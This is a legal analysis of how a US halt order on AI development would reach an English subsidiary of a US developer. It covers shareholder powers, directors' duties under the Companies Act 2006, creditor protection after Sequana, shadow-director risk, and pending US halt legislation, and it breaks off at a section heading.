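# Can a parent company lawfully order its foreign AI subsidiary to stop? Home-state halt orders and the duties of local directors

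## How a state's halt order reaches a foreign subsidiary

A halt order is a binding government order to stop developing, training or running an AI system. A government will normally address it to a company formed under its own law. However, AI developers may do part of their work through subsidiaries, which are separate companies that a parent company controls, and a subsidiary may be governed by another country's law. The home state is the state that issues the order and whose law governs the parent. The host state is the state where the subsidiary is registered and does its work.

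A home state's halt order reaches the subsidiary's work through two boards of directors. The parent's board must respond to the home state. The subsidiary's directors owe their duties to the subsidiary under host-state law, which may bar them from doing what the parent wants. No AI halt order has yet brought two such boards into conflict, so the guidance comes from ordinary company law and from earlier disputes over oil, lorry trailers, pipeline equipment and semiconductors.

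Suppose a Delaware corporation builds frontier AI models, and the US government orders it to stop. The corporation wholly owns an English private company, so there are no minority investors whose interests could differ from the parent's. The English company employs its own researchers, leases computing capacity in its own name, and is partway through a training run when the order arrives.

### Two companies, not one

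In English law, a properly registered company is a legal person separate from its owners, however much control one shareholder has over it, and courts disregard the separation only in exceptional cases (Valsan 2020, *National Report on the United Kingdom*). In the leading case, *Salomon v Salomon & Co Ltd*, from the 1890s, a bootmaker held all but six of his company's shares and still did not have to pay its debts. In the example, then, the Delaware parent owns shares in the English company, but it is the English company that rents the computing capacity and employs the researchers.

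Unlike a subsidiary, a branch is part of the parent company. If the Delaware corporation had opened a London office instead, it would employ the researchers and hold the lease itself. A halt order addressed to the corporation would cover the office without any further step under company law, and there would be no second board to persuade. English law would still govern matters such as dismissing the staff.

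Germany has special rules for groups of companies. The UK does not, and Valsan reports that the steering group behind the Companies Act 2006 considered a more integrated regime and saw no merit in it. The Act defines a holding company, broadly, as one that controls most of the votes in another company or can appoint and remove most of its board. This definition determines who counts as a parent for particular statutory purposes, but it does not give the parent a general right to command the subsidiary. Any such right has to come from the subsidiary's constitution, the parent's rights as a shareholder, or a contract.

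Most English private companies start from the model articles, a default constitution that applies unless the company writes its own. Under these articles, the directors manage the business. The shareholders have a reserve power to direct the board to do, or not do, a specified thing, but only by special resolution, which takes 75 per cent of the votes. In *Automatic Self-Cleansing Filter Syndicate v Cuninghame* (1906), which involved a similar division of power, the Court of Appeal held that directors could refuse to sell the company's business when they thought the sale unwise, even though a simple majority of shareholders had voted for it. A parent that owns every share always has enough votes for a special resolution, but it still has to pass one, and an email from its chief executive does not count as a resolution.

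### The parent's five routes

The Delaware parent has five ways to get the training run stopped. Two of them, a request to the local board and an instruction to the subsidiary's staff, legally depend on the board's agreement, although in practice the instruction can sometimes work without it.

**Asking the board.** The parent writes to the English directors, explains the order and asks them to suspend the work. The request has no legal force, so the directors meet and decide whether to comply. In most groups the request will be enough, partly because some of the directors are likely to be the parent's own executives. Directors chosen by a shareholder, known as nominee directors, still owe their duties to the English company.

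**Directing the board by shareholder resolution.** A sole shareholder can sign a written special resolution in an afternoon, and the directors have no vote on it. The directors must still carry it out, because the resolution does not itself stop a training run. Under the model articles, it also does not undo what the directors did before it passed. Some subsidiaries have articles that go further. Valsan describes dominant influence, a category in the Act's accounting provisions, as a right to give directions on operating and financial policy that bind the subsidiary's directors whether or not the directions benefit the subsidiary. That right must rest on the subsidiary's articles or on a written control contract that the articles permit. The accounting rules recognise such an arrangement but do not create one, so the Delaware parent would need to have put it in place before the order came.

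**Replacing the directors.** Under section 168 of the Companies Act 2006, shareholders can remove a director by simple majority, whatever the director's contract provides. This procedure is slow for an emergency because it requires 28 days' notice to the company and an actual meeting, at which the director may speak. Groups commonly avoid the delay by giving the parent a right in the articles to appoint and remove directors by written notice. Neither method requires the outgoing board's consent. But the new directors owe the English company the same duties as the old ones, so replacement helps only where the obstacle was a director's judgment, not where English law forbade the board to stop.

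**Instructing the staff.** Reporting lines in a technology group often cross company boundaries, so an engineer in London may take daily instructions from a manager in California. A message from that manager could end the training run within minutes. But the engineer works for the English company, which acts through its board, and the parent's manager can give legally binding instructions only to the extent that the board has delegated that power or accepted the practice. Bypassing the board is also risky for the parent, because English law can impose directors' duties on a shareholder who in fact runs the company.

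**Withdrawing inputs.** The parent can stop supplying the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), chips, money, or software and patent licences that the subsidiary depends on. The parent is dealing with its own property and contracts, so it does not need the English board's consent, though it may be in breach of contract if it promised funding or a licence for a fixed term. Withdrawal stops only work that depends on the parent. The Delaware corporation can shut off access to weights on its own servers, but it cannot cancel a lease of computing capacity to which it is not a party, and ending a licence does not erase a copy of the weights already on the subsidiary's machines. An English company with cash in the bank, its own code and a paid-up lease could carry on for some time.

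### Three questions with separate answers

Arguments about home-state orders tend to run together three matters that different bodies of law decide.

The home state's own law determines whether it may order the parent to act, and much depends on how the government words the order. It could tell the Delaware corporation to stop only its own work, which would leave out the English training run unless that run uses the parent's resources. It could tell the corporation to make its subsidiaries stop too. The corporation would then have to use its five routes, and would risk liability at home if it left one untried. Or the government could address the English company directly, as a person bound by US law. This form is the most contentious because the government would be claiming authority over what a company formed under another state's law does in that state.

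Whether the parent may instruct the subsidiary depends on host-state company law, the subsidiary's articles and any contract between the two. In the English example, the parent broadly has this power, provided it uses the right form. A US government halt order does not change the parent's powers under English law, whether or not the order is valid.

Whether the English directors may obey depends on their duties to their own company, which conflict more sharply with the parent's wishes if stopping would leave creditors unpaid. A host state may also have a blocking law, which forbids or penalises compliance with certain foreign orders. So the directors can break English law by acting on a properly passed shareholder resolution, even if the US order behind it is valid. By contrast, directors who have received no binding instruction may decide for themselves that suspending the run is best for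 their company, and then nobody needs to establish the parent's power over them.

### US halt powers in December 2026

Congress has passed no statute that expressly lets an official order a developer to stop training or running a model. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for government access to new models. It expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Ten days later the government found another way to order a halt.

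On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the AI developer Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence for a given activity. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, against specific counterparties. The Anthropic letter was far broader. It required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access the Mythos and Fable models, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown. Anthropic said it could not shut out only foreigners at short notice, and disabled the models for everyone. On 26 June Commerce exempted a list of trusted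 partners and Anthropic's foreign employees for one of the two models. It lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

The episode is the closest the US has come so far to a halt order, and it restricted the supply of the model without commanding any subsidiary. A similar letter would oblige the invented Delaware parent to cut its English company off from the named models, since the company and most of its researchers would be foreign persons. This would be a compulsory withdrawal of inputs, so the English board would have nothing to approve. It would be much harder to use such a letter to stop a training run that used only the subsidiary's own code and weights. Continued use of a copy already in England might also be much harder to stop, because the licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports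 and transfers.

The letter's legal basis is also uncertain. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce concluded in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and that a bill pending in Congress would grant the power over remote access that Commerce assumed in the letter. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the letter set aside. The remote access question could be decisive for a foreign subsidiary. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that the weights of leading US models stay in the United States while customers abroad use them through the cloud. If such use is not an export, English researchers working on weights held in a US data centre receive nothing that Commerce can license.

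Members of Congress want a more direct power. Rep. Ted Lieu's office complained that Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut the two models down. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others, so an unreleased model in training at an English subsidiary would probably fall outside it.

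*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broader proposals that were under consideration by 4 December, none of which is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would give the Commerce Secretary the power to issue emergency halt orders. That power would take effect almost at once, while most of the bill's other measures would wait 18 months. Its sponsors reserve the power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The third proposal is a revised version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan brought forward in July.

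The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, shows how a drafter might deal with corporate groups. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model (one trained with more than 10^26 operations) on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and be renewable. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds, so the Delaware parent would have to press its subsidiary to stop before any judge had examined the order's merits. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, with criminal liability for wilful violations.

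An order under the July bill would bind "each affiliate" of the developer, as well as anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with those it binds. Unless it provided otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the halted model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so the English company could not avoid the order by fine-tuning its copy. On paper, this is the contentious form of order, addressed to the subsidiary as well as the parent.

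The bill defines an affiliate as an entity that, "through an intermediary", controls another, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. US securities rules use a similar formula but also cover direct control. Read literally, the bill's definition leaves out a subsidiary whose shares the parent holds directly, and the English company is such a subsidiary. A court might well treat the omission as a drafting error. The clause on acting in concert would cover a subsidiary that carried on with the parent's quiet approval, but probably not one that defied the parent.

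The other gap is that neither the definition nor the clause on who is bound distinguishes foreign affiliates from domestic ones. US courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, and in *Morrison v National Australia Bank* (2010) the Supreme Court held that a general reference to foreign commerce in a definition is not enough. The English company could argue that "each affiliate" is no clearer. It is unknown whether the wording will survive, because by 26 November Trahan had published a summary of the revised bill but no text, according to Broadband Breakfast.

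## What the directors of a British subsidiary owe when told to stop

When the Delaware parent tells its English subsidiary to stop the training run, the English directors must test the instruction against their general duties under the Companies Act 2006. They owe these duties to the English company, not to the parent or the US government. While the company is solvent and has a single shareholder, the duties rarely prevent directors from carrying out an instruction given in the proper form. Complying is much harder if stopping would leave the company unable to pay its debts.

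### The four main duties

Section 171 requires directors to follow the company's constitution and to use their powers only for proper purposes. For this part of the Act, the constitution includes resolutions that the shareholders pass under the articles (section 257). Once the parent passes a special resolution to stop the run, the directors therefore have a statutory duty to act on it. The proper-purpose rule also limits how they can resist, so they could not protect the run by issuing shares to a friendly investor. In *Howard Smith v Ampol Petroleum* (1974), a board issued new shares so that two shareholders who together held 55 per cent would lose their majority. The Privy Council held the issue invalid, although the directors had not acted for personal gain.

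Under section 172, directors must do what they honestly think is most likely to make the company succeed for the benefit of its members (its shareholders) as a whole. They must consider the long term, employees, business relationships, the community and environment, the company's reputation, and fairness between members. In a wholly owned subsidiary the parent is the only member, but the directors must still pursue the subsidiary's own success. On a strict reading, a US fine on the parent matters only to the extent that it would affect the subsidiary, for example by leaving the parent unable to fund the subsidiary's research.

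A company may also have purposes other than benefiting its members, and section 172(2) then requires the directors to pursue those purposes. If the English company's articles committed it to developing AI safely, its directors could stop a dangerous run without having to show that stopping would benefit the shareholder.

Section 173 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgment. They can agree with the parent's order to stop, but they must consider it themselves before passing it on to staff. The Act has two exceptions to this duty. A director may follow an agreement, properly made by the company, that restricts the board's future discretion, and may also act in any way that the constitution authorises. A group could use the first exception by having the English company agree in advance to suspend work whenever a halt order binds the parent. The second covers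 action authorised by a special resolution. Valsan cautions that even a director following such an agreement cannot give up judgment altogether and still owes the section 172 duty.

Section 174 requires directors to exercise reasonable care, skill and diligence. Each director must have the knowledge that the role calls for and use any further expertise he or she has. A machine-learning researcher on the board would have to use that expertise to judge how dangerous the run is. All the directors would need to read the order, find out whom it binds, and compare the losses from pausing the run with those from cancelling it. Developers normally save copies of a model at intervals during training, so a pause need not destroy the work already done.

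### The case for obedience

The parent's position is strongest when it owns every share and the subsidiary can comfortably pay its debts. The directors are supposed to benefit the members, and the parent, as the only member, has told them what it wants. *Corporate Governance of a Subsidiary in a Group Context* (Tretzmueller-Szauer, 2024) says that the interests of a solvent subsidiary are likely to include those of its shareholders.

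If the board hesitates, the parent can pass a special resolution under the reserve power in *The Companies (Model Articles) Regulations 2008*. The resolution should state specific steps, such as "suspend the training run and preserve the saved weights", so that the board has little to dispute. An instruction to "comply with US law" would leave the board to work out what US law requires of an English company.

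Under the *Duomatic* principle, named after a 1969 case, English courts can treat the informal but fully informed agreement of all the shareholders as if it were a resolution. A message from the parent's chief executive might therefore bind the English company, if the chief executive had authority to decide for the parent as shareholder and was plainly doing so. An engineering manager's instruction to switch off a cluster would probably not qualify, so a parent in a hurry would be unwise to rely on the principle. Pinsent Masons' *Corporate governance for UK group companies and subsidiaries* advises groups to exercise influence through formal shareholder decisions, with clear records, instead of informal instructions.

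Replacing the directors under section 168 takes longer, because the parent must give 28 days' notice ("special notice") and cannot avoid the meeting by signing a written resolution. A director facing removal may have written representations sent to the members and keeps any right to compensation for losing the post, as Company Law Club's *Removal of a director from office* notes. Under the Companies Act 2006, a board that wants to delay can take up to 21 days to call a meeting that a shareholder has demanded, and can set it for up to 28 days after the notice of the meeting goes out, for a total of up to seven weeks. With a cooperative board the process can be much quicker, because special notice is still valid if the company receives it and then calls the meeting for a date before the 28 days are up.

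The parent can change the board's decision faster by adding directors than by removing them. The model articles let shareholders appoint a director by ordinary resolution, and they can do so in writing because the bar on written resolutions applies only to removal. If three English directors oppose a halt, the parent could appoint four more in an afternoon. Any new director could then call a board meeting, with notice to all the others, and the majority would decide. Since 18 November 2025, however, new directors have had to verify their identity before they act, and Pinsent Masons warns that incomplete checks can delay appointments. A parent that expects a halt order would benefit from having candidates who have already completed the checks.

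The parent can also ratify a breach of duty, meaning forgive it after the event. If the directors stopped the run within an hour of the parent's phone call without considering the English company's interests, the members could ratify any resulting negligence or breach of duty by resolution under section 239 of the Companies Act 2006. The official notes to the Act explain that votes in favour by the director concerned, or by anyone connected with that director, do not count.

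This voting rule could matter in a technology group with a powerful founder. A company counts as connected with a director who has an interest in at least 20 per cent of its shares. If the founder held that much of the Delaware parent and also sat on the English board, the parent's votes would not count towards ratifying the founder's conduct. But Ashfords' *Correcting Directors Errors* notes that a unanimous decision of the shareholders can still ratify it, so a parent that is the sole shareholder could still do so.

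The Court of Appeal applied this principle to a negligence claim in *Multinational Gas v Multinational Gas Services* (1983). Three oil companies owned a joint venture that ran up heavy losses and went into liquidation, and its liquidator sued the directors. The court held that there was no claim because all the shareholders had approved the decisions while the company was solvent. On that reasoning, the English company could not later sue its directors for obeying a unanimous and lawful shareholder decision to abandon a training run, provided that it could pay its debts.

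### When the directors choose to stop

The directors may not need an instruction to stop. They might read the evidence behind the US order and conclude that the model is too dangerous to keep training. An accident would expose the English company to claims and ruin its reputation, and section 172 lets the directors weigh the harm to the community too. If defying the parent would mean losing chips, funding or access to the group's models, a board could also reasonably decide that finishing the training run was not worth it.

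Courts rarely second-guess such choices. According to a case report in New Law Journal, the test is whether the director honestly considered the decision to be in the company's interests, not whether a judge would have made the same decision. Valsan reads section 172 as permitting a decision that benefits the parent at the subsidiary's expense, if the directors can justify it by its long-term benefits to the subsidiary. For example, a board could give up this year's model to keep the parent's support for the next one.

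Directors who are also executives of the parent need to take more care, because they owe a duty to each company. Such a director might be personally responsible in Delaware for ensuring that the group obeys the order. Section 175 requires directors to avoid conflicts between their duties to different companies. The English company's shareholders, or its directors who have no such conflict, can authorise the conflict if they know the relevant facts. Authorisation does not entitle the executive to vote against the English company's interests.

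Many subsidiary boards do not discuss their own company's interests separately from the group's. The leading English case on decisions made this way is *Charterbridge Corporation Ltd v Lloyds Bank*, which Mr Justice Pennycuick decided in 1969. Castleford, a property company, had guaranteed the bank debts of Pomeroy, the company that headed its group, and had put up its land as security. Castleford's directors had considered only the group's interests. Charterbridge, which had agreed to buy the land, argued that this made the security invalid.

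Pennycuick rejected the argument, since under it even a transaction that was good for the company would have failed merely because the directors had not thought about it properly. He also rejected the bank's opposite argument that benefit to the group was enough. He said that directors could not sacrifice their own company, and that this was especially clear where it had creditors of its own. Where the directors had not considered its interests separately, he would ask whether "an intelligent and honest man" in their position could reasonably have believed that the transaction benefited their company. He thought such a man could have believed it here, because Castleford depended on Pomeroy, which had guaranteed its lease and sometimes paid its rent.

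Directors told to halt can meet the test more easily if their company cannot work without the parent. If the training run uses the parent's weights and money, an honest director could easily believe that stopping was better than losing both. Directors of a company with its own code, a paid-up lease and £180 million of debts would find it harder to defend stopping without discussion. Pennycuick did not need this part of his reasoning to decide the case, but later courts have adopted the test. A board can largely avoid relying on it by meeting to consider the company's interests before stopping.

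### Minority shareholders and unlawful acts

The case for obeying the parent is weaker when it is not the only shareholder. If the Delaware parent owned 80 per cent of the English company and the English company's founders owned the rest, the parent could still pass a special resolution. But the directors would have to act fairly between the parent and the founders, and the parent's consent alone would no longer amount to unanimous shareholder consent. Ashfords points out that even ratifying a breach may unfairly prejudice a minority. The founders could ask a court for relief, and the usual remedy is an order that the majority buy their shares at a fair price.

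*Scottish Co-operative Wholesale Society v Meyer* (1959) concerned conduct similar to a parent withdrawing inputs from its AI subsidiary. The society set up a subsidiary to make rayon cloth, with two minority shareholders who knew the trade. When it no longer needed them, it deprived the subsidiary of materials and let the business decline. The House of Lords ordered the society to buy the minority's shares and criticised the nominee directors for doing nothing to protect the subsidiary. A parent under a genuine halt order has a far better reason for cutting off supplies, which might well defeat a claim of unfairness, but the nominee directors would still have to consider how the loss of supplies affected the subsidiary. Local directors can also go to court to keep the business running, as the French directors of Fruehauf's subsidiary did in 1965.

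If the subsidiary has other shareholders, the company must also send each of them any proposed written resolution, and a hostile board may refuse to do so. In March 2024, the owners of 47.6 per cent of a medical information company asked it to circulate a resolution appointing an independent director, but the deadlocked board did not. Judge Cadwallader gave judgment in November 2025, in *Simon Philip Webster & Anor v ESMS Global Limited & Ors*. Mishcon de Reya's *Court confirms right for shareholders to require circulation of written resolutions* explains that members can compel circulation through the courts but cannot circulate the resolution themselves. Twenty months would be far too slow for a halt order, so a majority parent facing a hostile board should demand a meeting instead.

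Even a unanimous shareholder resolution cannot authorise the directors to break English law. The most direct obstacle would be a blocking law, the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which allows a British minister to forbid people doing business in the UK to comply with foreign trade measures that damage British trading interests. If a minister issued such a direction against the US halt order, the English directors would have to disobey the parent.

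Under employment law, an employer planning to dismiss 100 or more staff at one establishment within 90 days must begin consulting their representatives at least 45 days before the first dismissal takes effect. So even if the board stopped the computers tonight, it could not lawfully dismiss all the researchers tomorrow. Breaking the lease of computing capacity would ordinarily not be an offence, but the company would be liable for damages, and the directors would have to ask whether it could afford them.

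### Creditors and the *Sequana* decision

The most important limit on the parent's power protects the subsidiary's creditors. Section 172 is subject to any rule that requires directors to consider creditors, and the UK Supreme Court's *BTI 2014 LLC (Appellant) v Sequana SA and others (Respondents)* (2022), usually known as *Sequana*, explains when such a rule applies.

In May 2009 an English company called AWA paid a dividend of €135 million to Sequana, its French parent and only shareholder. AWA was solvent and the dividend complied with the statutory accounting rules. But AWA was liable for part of the cost of cleaning up a polluted river in Wisconsin, and nobody knew how large the bill would be. It turned out to be much larger than the directors had estimated, and AWA went into insolvent administration in October 2018. BTI, which had acquired AWA's claims, sued the directors for the amount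 of the dividend, arguing that they should have considered creditors' interests because there was a real risk of insolvency when the dividend was paid.

All five justices rejected the claim. They held that a real risk of future insolvency does not require directors to consider creditors' interests. According to the majority, the creditor duty begins once the directors know or should know that the company is insolvent or on the verge of it, or will probably enter insolvent liquidation or administration. Lord Reed and Lady Arden agreed about the financial conditions but left open whether the directors' knowledge matters.

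Once the duty to consider creditors' interests begins, directors must balance those interests against the shareholders', giving the creditors more weight as the company's finances worsen. The creditors' interests become paramount only when an insolvent liquidation or administration is inevitable. The directors owe this duty to the company, so an individual landlord or supplier cannot sue them for breaching it. In practice, a liquidator would bring the claim in the company's name.

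The court also held that shareholders cannot authorise or ratify a breach of the creditor duty. The English directors therefore cannot rely on *Multinational Gas* if the company is already insolvent, or if the transaction would make it so.

The English company may be solvent until its directors decide to stop. Phillips, Arnold and Kok, in *BTI 2014 LLC v Sequana SA*, quote Lord Reed and Lady Arden as applying the rule to a transaction that would itself make the company insolvent. The majority's test probably leads to the same result, since a board that knows its decision will make the company insolvent also knows that insolvency is close. *Sequana* concerned a dividend, whereas stopping a training run pays nothing to the parent. The harm to creditors could be just as great, though, so a board should assume that the rule applies. Phillips and colleagues say that the court did not decide exactly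 when, short of actual insolvency, shareholders lose the power to ratify.

### The example in numbers

Suppose the English company has assets of £300 million and debts of £180 million, so it could pay everyone and have £120 million left. Stopping the run for good would reduce its assets to £240 million, because unfinished work and specialised equipment would be worth less. It would also create £150 million of new debts for ending the lease, cancelling other contracts and making staff redundant. Stopping would therefore cost £210 million in total and leave the company £90 million short of what it owes.

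| Position | Assets | Debts | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the halt | £300m | £180m | £120m surplus |
| After stopping, with no support | £240m | £330m | £90m shortfall |
| After stopping, with £150m from the parent as a loan | £390m | £480m | £90m shortfall |
| After stopping, with £150m from the parent that it cannot reclaim | £390m | £330m | £60m surplus |

If all the creditors ranked equally and the liquidation cost nothing, each would get about 73p in the pound. The creditors owed the original £180 million, who could have expected full payment the day before, would lose about £49 million. The directors could not justify this loss on the ground that the parent owned every share and had voted for it. Without outside money, the parent's resolution would not protect them against a liquidator's claim, and they should refuse to cancel everything on those terms.

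The answer changes if the parent binds itself to pay £150 million that it cannot reclaim, because the English company can then meet all its debts with £60 million to spare. The creditors lose nothing, the ordinary section 172 duty applies, and the parent's approval is effective again. A promise of exactly £90 million would cover the shortfall but leave no margin for error, so the company would still border on insolvency.

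The form of the parent's promise matters as much as the amount. An ordinary loan adds as much debt as cash, so it does not reduce the shortfall. Outside creditors are better off if the parent lends on terms that it will be repaid after everyone else, because the parent would then bear the £90 million loss. The directors would also need to check that the money would arrive in time, because a company that cannot pay its bills when they fall due can be insolvent even if its assets exceed its debts.

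The promise must also be legally binding. In *Kleinwort Benson v Malaysia Mining Corporation* (1989), a parent had told a bank by letter that its policy was to ensure that its subsidiary could always meet its liabilities. When the subsidiary failed, the bank lost its claim because the Court of Appeal held that the letter was a statement of the parent's current policy, not a promise to keep to it. The English directors should want a deed or contract that a liquidator could enforce, signed before they cancel anything. They should also ask whether the parent could pay, since a halt order might destroy its own revenue.

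The board may also be unable to approve such an agreement validly. Under the model articles, a director with an interest in a proposed transaction cannot vote on it or count towards the quorum, which is normally two. If two of the three English directors are also directors of the parent, they may count as interested in a contract with it, leaving only one director and no quorum. The parent can lift the restriction by ordinary resolution.

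Pausing may avoid the problem entirely. Suppose the company keeps its staff and lease during a pause, at a cost of £20 million a month in wages and rent. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order and one final order could together last 135 days. A pause of that length would cost about £90 million and leave a cushion of £30 million. The directors could comply with the first order without endangering the creditors, then reassess before each renewal. They would need to start taking creditors into account well before the cushion ran out.

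Refusing to stop is not always better for creditors either. If the parent responded by cutting off money and model access, the English company might fail anyway, perhaps with only £200 million to pay the same £330 million of debts. Creditors would then get about 61p in the pound, compared with 73p in an orderly halt. Directors who let the losses grow once there is no reasonable prospect of avoiding an insolvent liquidation also risk personal liability for wrongful trading under the Insolvency Act 1986.

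### Why the parent does not need the US order enforced

The US government could not get an English court to enforce its halt order against the subsidiary, because English courts do not enforce another state's penal, tax or other public laws. In *Government of India v Taylor* (1955), the House of Lords refused to let India claim unpaid tax in the liquidation of an English company. In *United States v Inkley* (1989), the Court of Appeal refused to enforce a US judgment on a bail bond against a man who had gone home to Britain. The judgment was civil in form, but the court looked at its purpose, which was to make the criminal justice system work. An order to halt AI training for public safety would be an even clearer exercise of government power.

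The parent does not need such enforcement, because its powers as a shareholder come from English law. A special resolution to stop the run has the same force whether the parent passed it to obey a US government order or to save money. If the directors ignored the resolution and the parent went to court, the judge would be enforcing the English company's articles.

The directors might reply that the parent was merely a front for the US government. English courts also refuse indirect enforcement, for example where a foreign liquidator sues only to collect money for a tax authority. The argument would probably fail against a parent that owns the company and faces penalties of its own, because such a parent has a real interest in the outcome. It would be stronger if US officials had taken control of the parent and were passing the resolutions themselves.

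The directors can still take the US order into account as a fact, considering how it will affect the parent and, through the parent, their own company. But the order does not normally excuse the English company from its contracts. Unless the lease of computing capacity allows for foreign government orders, the landlord can claim the full rent or damages, which is partly why stopping is so expensive in the example.

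### What to record, and when to resign

The model articles require the company to keep a written record of every board decision for at least ten years. After *Sequana*, DLA Piper (2022) advised directors of companies in financial difficulty to take professional advice early, keep their financial information up to date, and record both their decisions and their reasons. The record of a decision about a halt should include the US order, the parent's request or resolution, and any evidence of danger the parent could share. It should also include a forecast of cash and debts for each option, including a pause, and a signed copy of any funding promise.

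The minutes should explain why the chosen course was right for the English company. The parent's demand would be a poor reason on its own unless a valid resolution was attached. The minutes should also note which directors work for the parent, how the board dealt with that conflict, and what advice it received on blocking laws. This record helps the parent too, because evidence that the board made its own decision makes it harder to argue that the parent was acting as a shadow director, someone whose instructions the board habitually follows.

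A director who disagrees should normally have the objection minuted before considering resignation. Resigning does not cancel liability for decisions the director has already taken part in, and it may remove the only person arguing for the creditors. It also helps the parent, which can fill the vacancy at once. If only one director is left, the model articles let that director take decisions alone unless another article requires a larger board, so a resignation could leave a single nominee of the parent in charge. A director who resigns may also lose compensation that would have been payable on removal.

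Resignation is more useful when a director has no lawful way to stay. An executive of the parent who can no longer fulfil their duties to both companies should probably leave the English board before the vote. A director whose colleagues insist on breaking the law or stripping the company of its assets, despite clear advice against it, should probably also resign, after objecting in writing and suggesting that the board consult an insolvency practitioner. A former director still may not exploit information or opportunities that came with the post, so resigning would not free the head of research to take the half-trained model to a competitor.

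## When English law treats the parent as a director

A parent that tells its English subsidiary to stop a training run does not normally become responsible for managing the subsidiary. But English law can treat the parent as a shadow director if the appointed directors habitually follow its instructions, or as a de facto director if it does a director's job without a valid appointment. Either kind of director can be a company or an individual, so in the example both the Delaware parent and its chief executive risk being treated as directors.

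### One instruction or a habit

Under section 251 of the Companies Act 2006, a shadow director is a person whose "directions or instructions" the directors are "accustomed" to follow. A single halt instruction should not meet that test. Witney (2016), in *Duties owed by shadow directors*, says that even occasional obedience is not enough, and that the person must control all the directors or at least a governing majority of them. A parent that had left the English company alone for years would not become a shadow director just because the board agreed to one halt.

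However, many parents give instructions routinely. If the head office in California already approves every training run and sets every research budget, and the English directors always go along with it, the halt order continues an existing pattern. In *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell* (2000), Lord Justice Morritt held that a shadow director needs real influence over the company's affairs, but not over all of them. Advice can count as an instruction, whatever the parties call it. The law firm CMS took the decision to mean that influence over a company's core activities is enough. For an AI developer, those activities surely include training models.

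Morritt also said that the board's obedience need not be mechanical. Directors can think carefully about each of the parent's instructions and still be accustomed to following them, so detailed minutes protect the English directors better than they protect the parent.

Courts have been more lenient with lenders. Witney cites a case in which the judge thought it significant that the lenders were defending their own interests and that the directors were free to refuse their terms. A parent that threatens to cut off access to its model weights can make a similar argument, but the argument is less convincing if the parent can also replace the board the same day.

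### The exemption for parent companies

Under section 251(3), a parent company is not a shadow director of its subsidiary "by reason only" that the subsidiary's directors are accustomed to following its instructions. The Act's definition of a body corporate includes foreign companies, so the Delaware parent qualifies. The exemption applies to directors' general duties, to transactions that need the members' approval, and to contracts with a sole member who is also a director.

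It does not protect the parent's executives. *In re Hydrodam (Corby) Limited* (1994) concerned a company at the bottom of a chain of subsidiaries. Its only appointed directors were two Channel Island companies. When it failed, its liquidator sued 14 defendants, including its ultimate parent, Eagle Trust, and all of Eagle Trust's directors. Mr Justice Millett struck out the claims against two of those directors because the liquidator had no evidence that they had taken any part in the subsidiary's affairs.

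Millett said that if a parent's directors give instructions collectively, as its board, the parent may be a shadow director but they are not. Individual executives who give instructions personally can become shadow directors themselves, and be liable as such. Millett thought this was more likely in practice. The chief executive of the Delaware parent is therefore safer voting for a halt at a board meeting than regularly emailing orders to London.

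The duties that an executive in that position would owe the English company are less clear. In *Ultraframe v Fielding* (2005), Mr Justice Lewison doubted that meeting the statutory definition was enough to create a director's fiduciary duties, such as loyalty. Mr Justice Newey disagreed in *Vivendi v Richards* (2013), at least for the instructions that the shadow director gives. Since 2015 the Act has applied the general duties to shadow directors so far as those duties are "capable of so applying".

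Witney criticises this wording as too rigid, particularly on conflicts of interest. A company's articles often excuse conflicts for its appointed directors, but a shadow director usually cannot rely on those provisions. A Californian executive who habitually instructed the English board could owe loyalty to both companies and have no obvious way to get the English company to authorise the conflict.

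### Whether a foreign halt order is an "enactment"

Under section 251(2)(b), a person is not a shadow director merely because the directors follow instructions that person gives in exercising "a function conferred by or under an enactment". A parent passing on a US halt order might try to rely on this exception.

Section 1293 of the Act, in *Part 46 General supplementary provisions* (2024), defines "enactment" to include subordinate legislation and the laws of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. It does not mention foreign law. Because the list begins with "includes", the parent could argue that it is incomplete. But everything on it is legislation from within the UK, so an English court would probably not read a US statute into it.

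The parent would also have to show that it was exercising a function. Under the US bills now before Congress, that function belongs to the official who issues the order, and the parent only has to obey. Even if a US statute counted as an enactment, the exception would protect the Commerce Secretary and not the Delaware parent. A future US law might give parents an express power to instruct their affiliates. That would meet this objection, but not the objection that a US statute is not an enactment.

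### Doing a director's job

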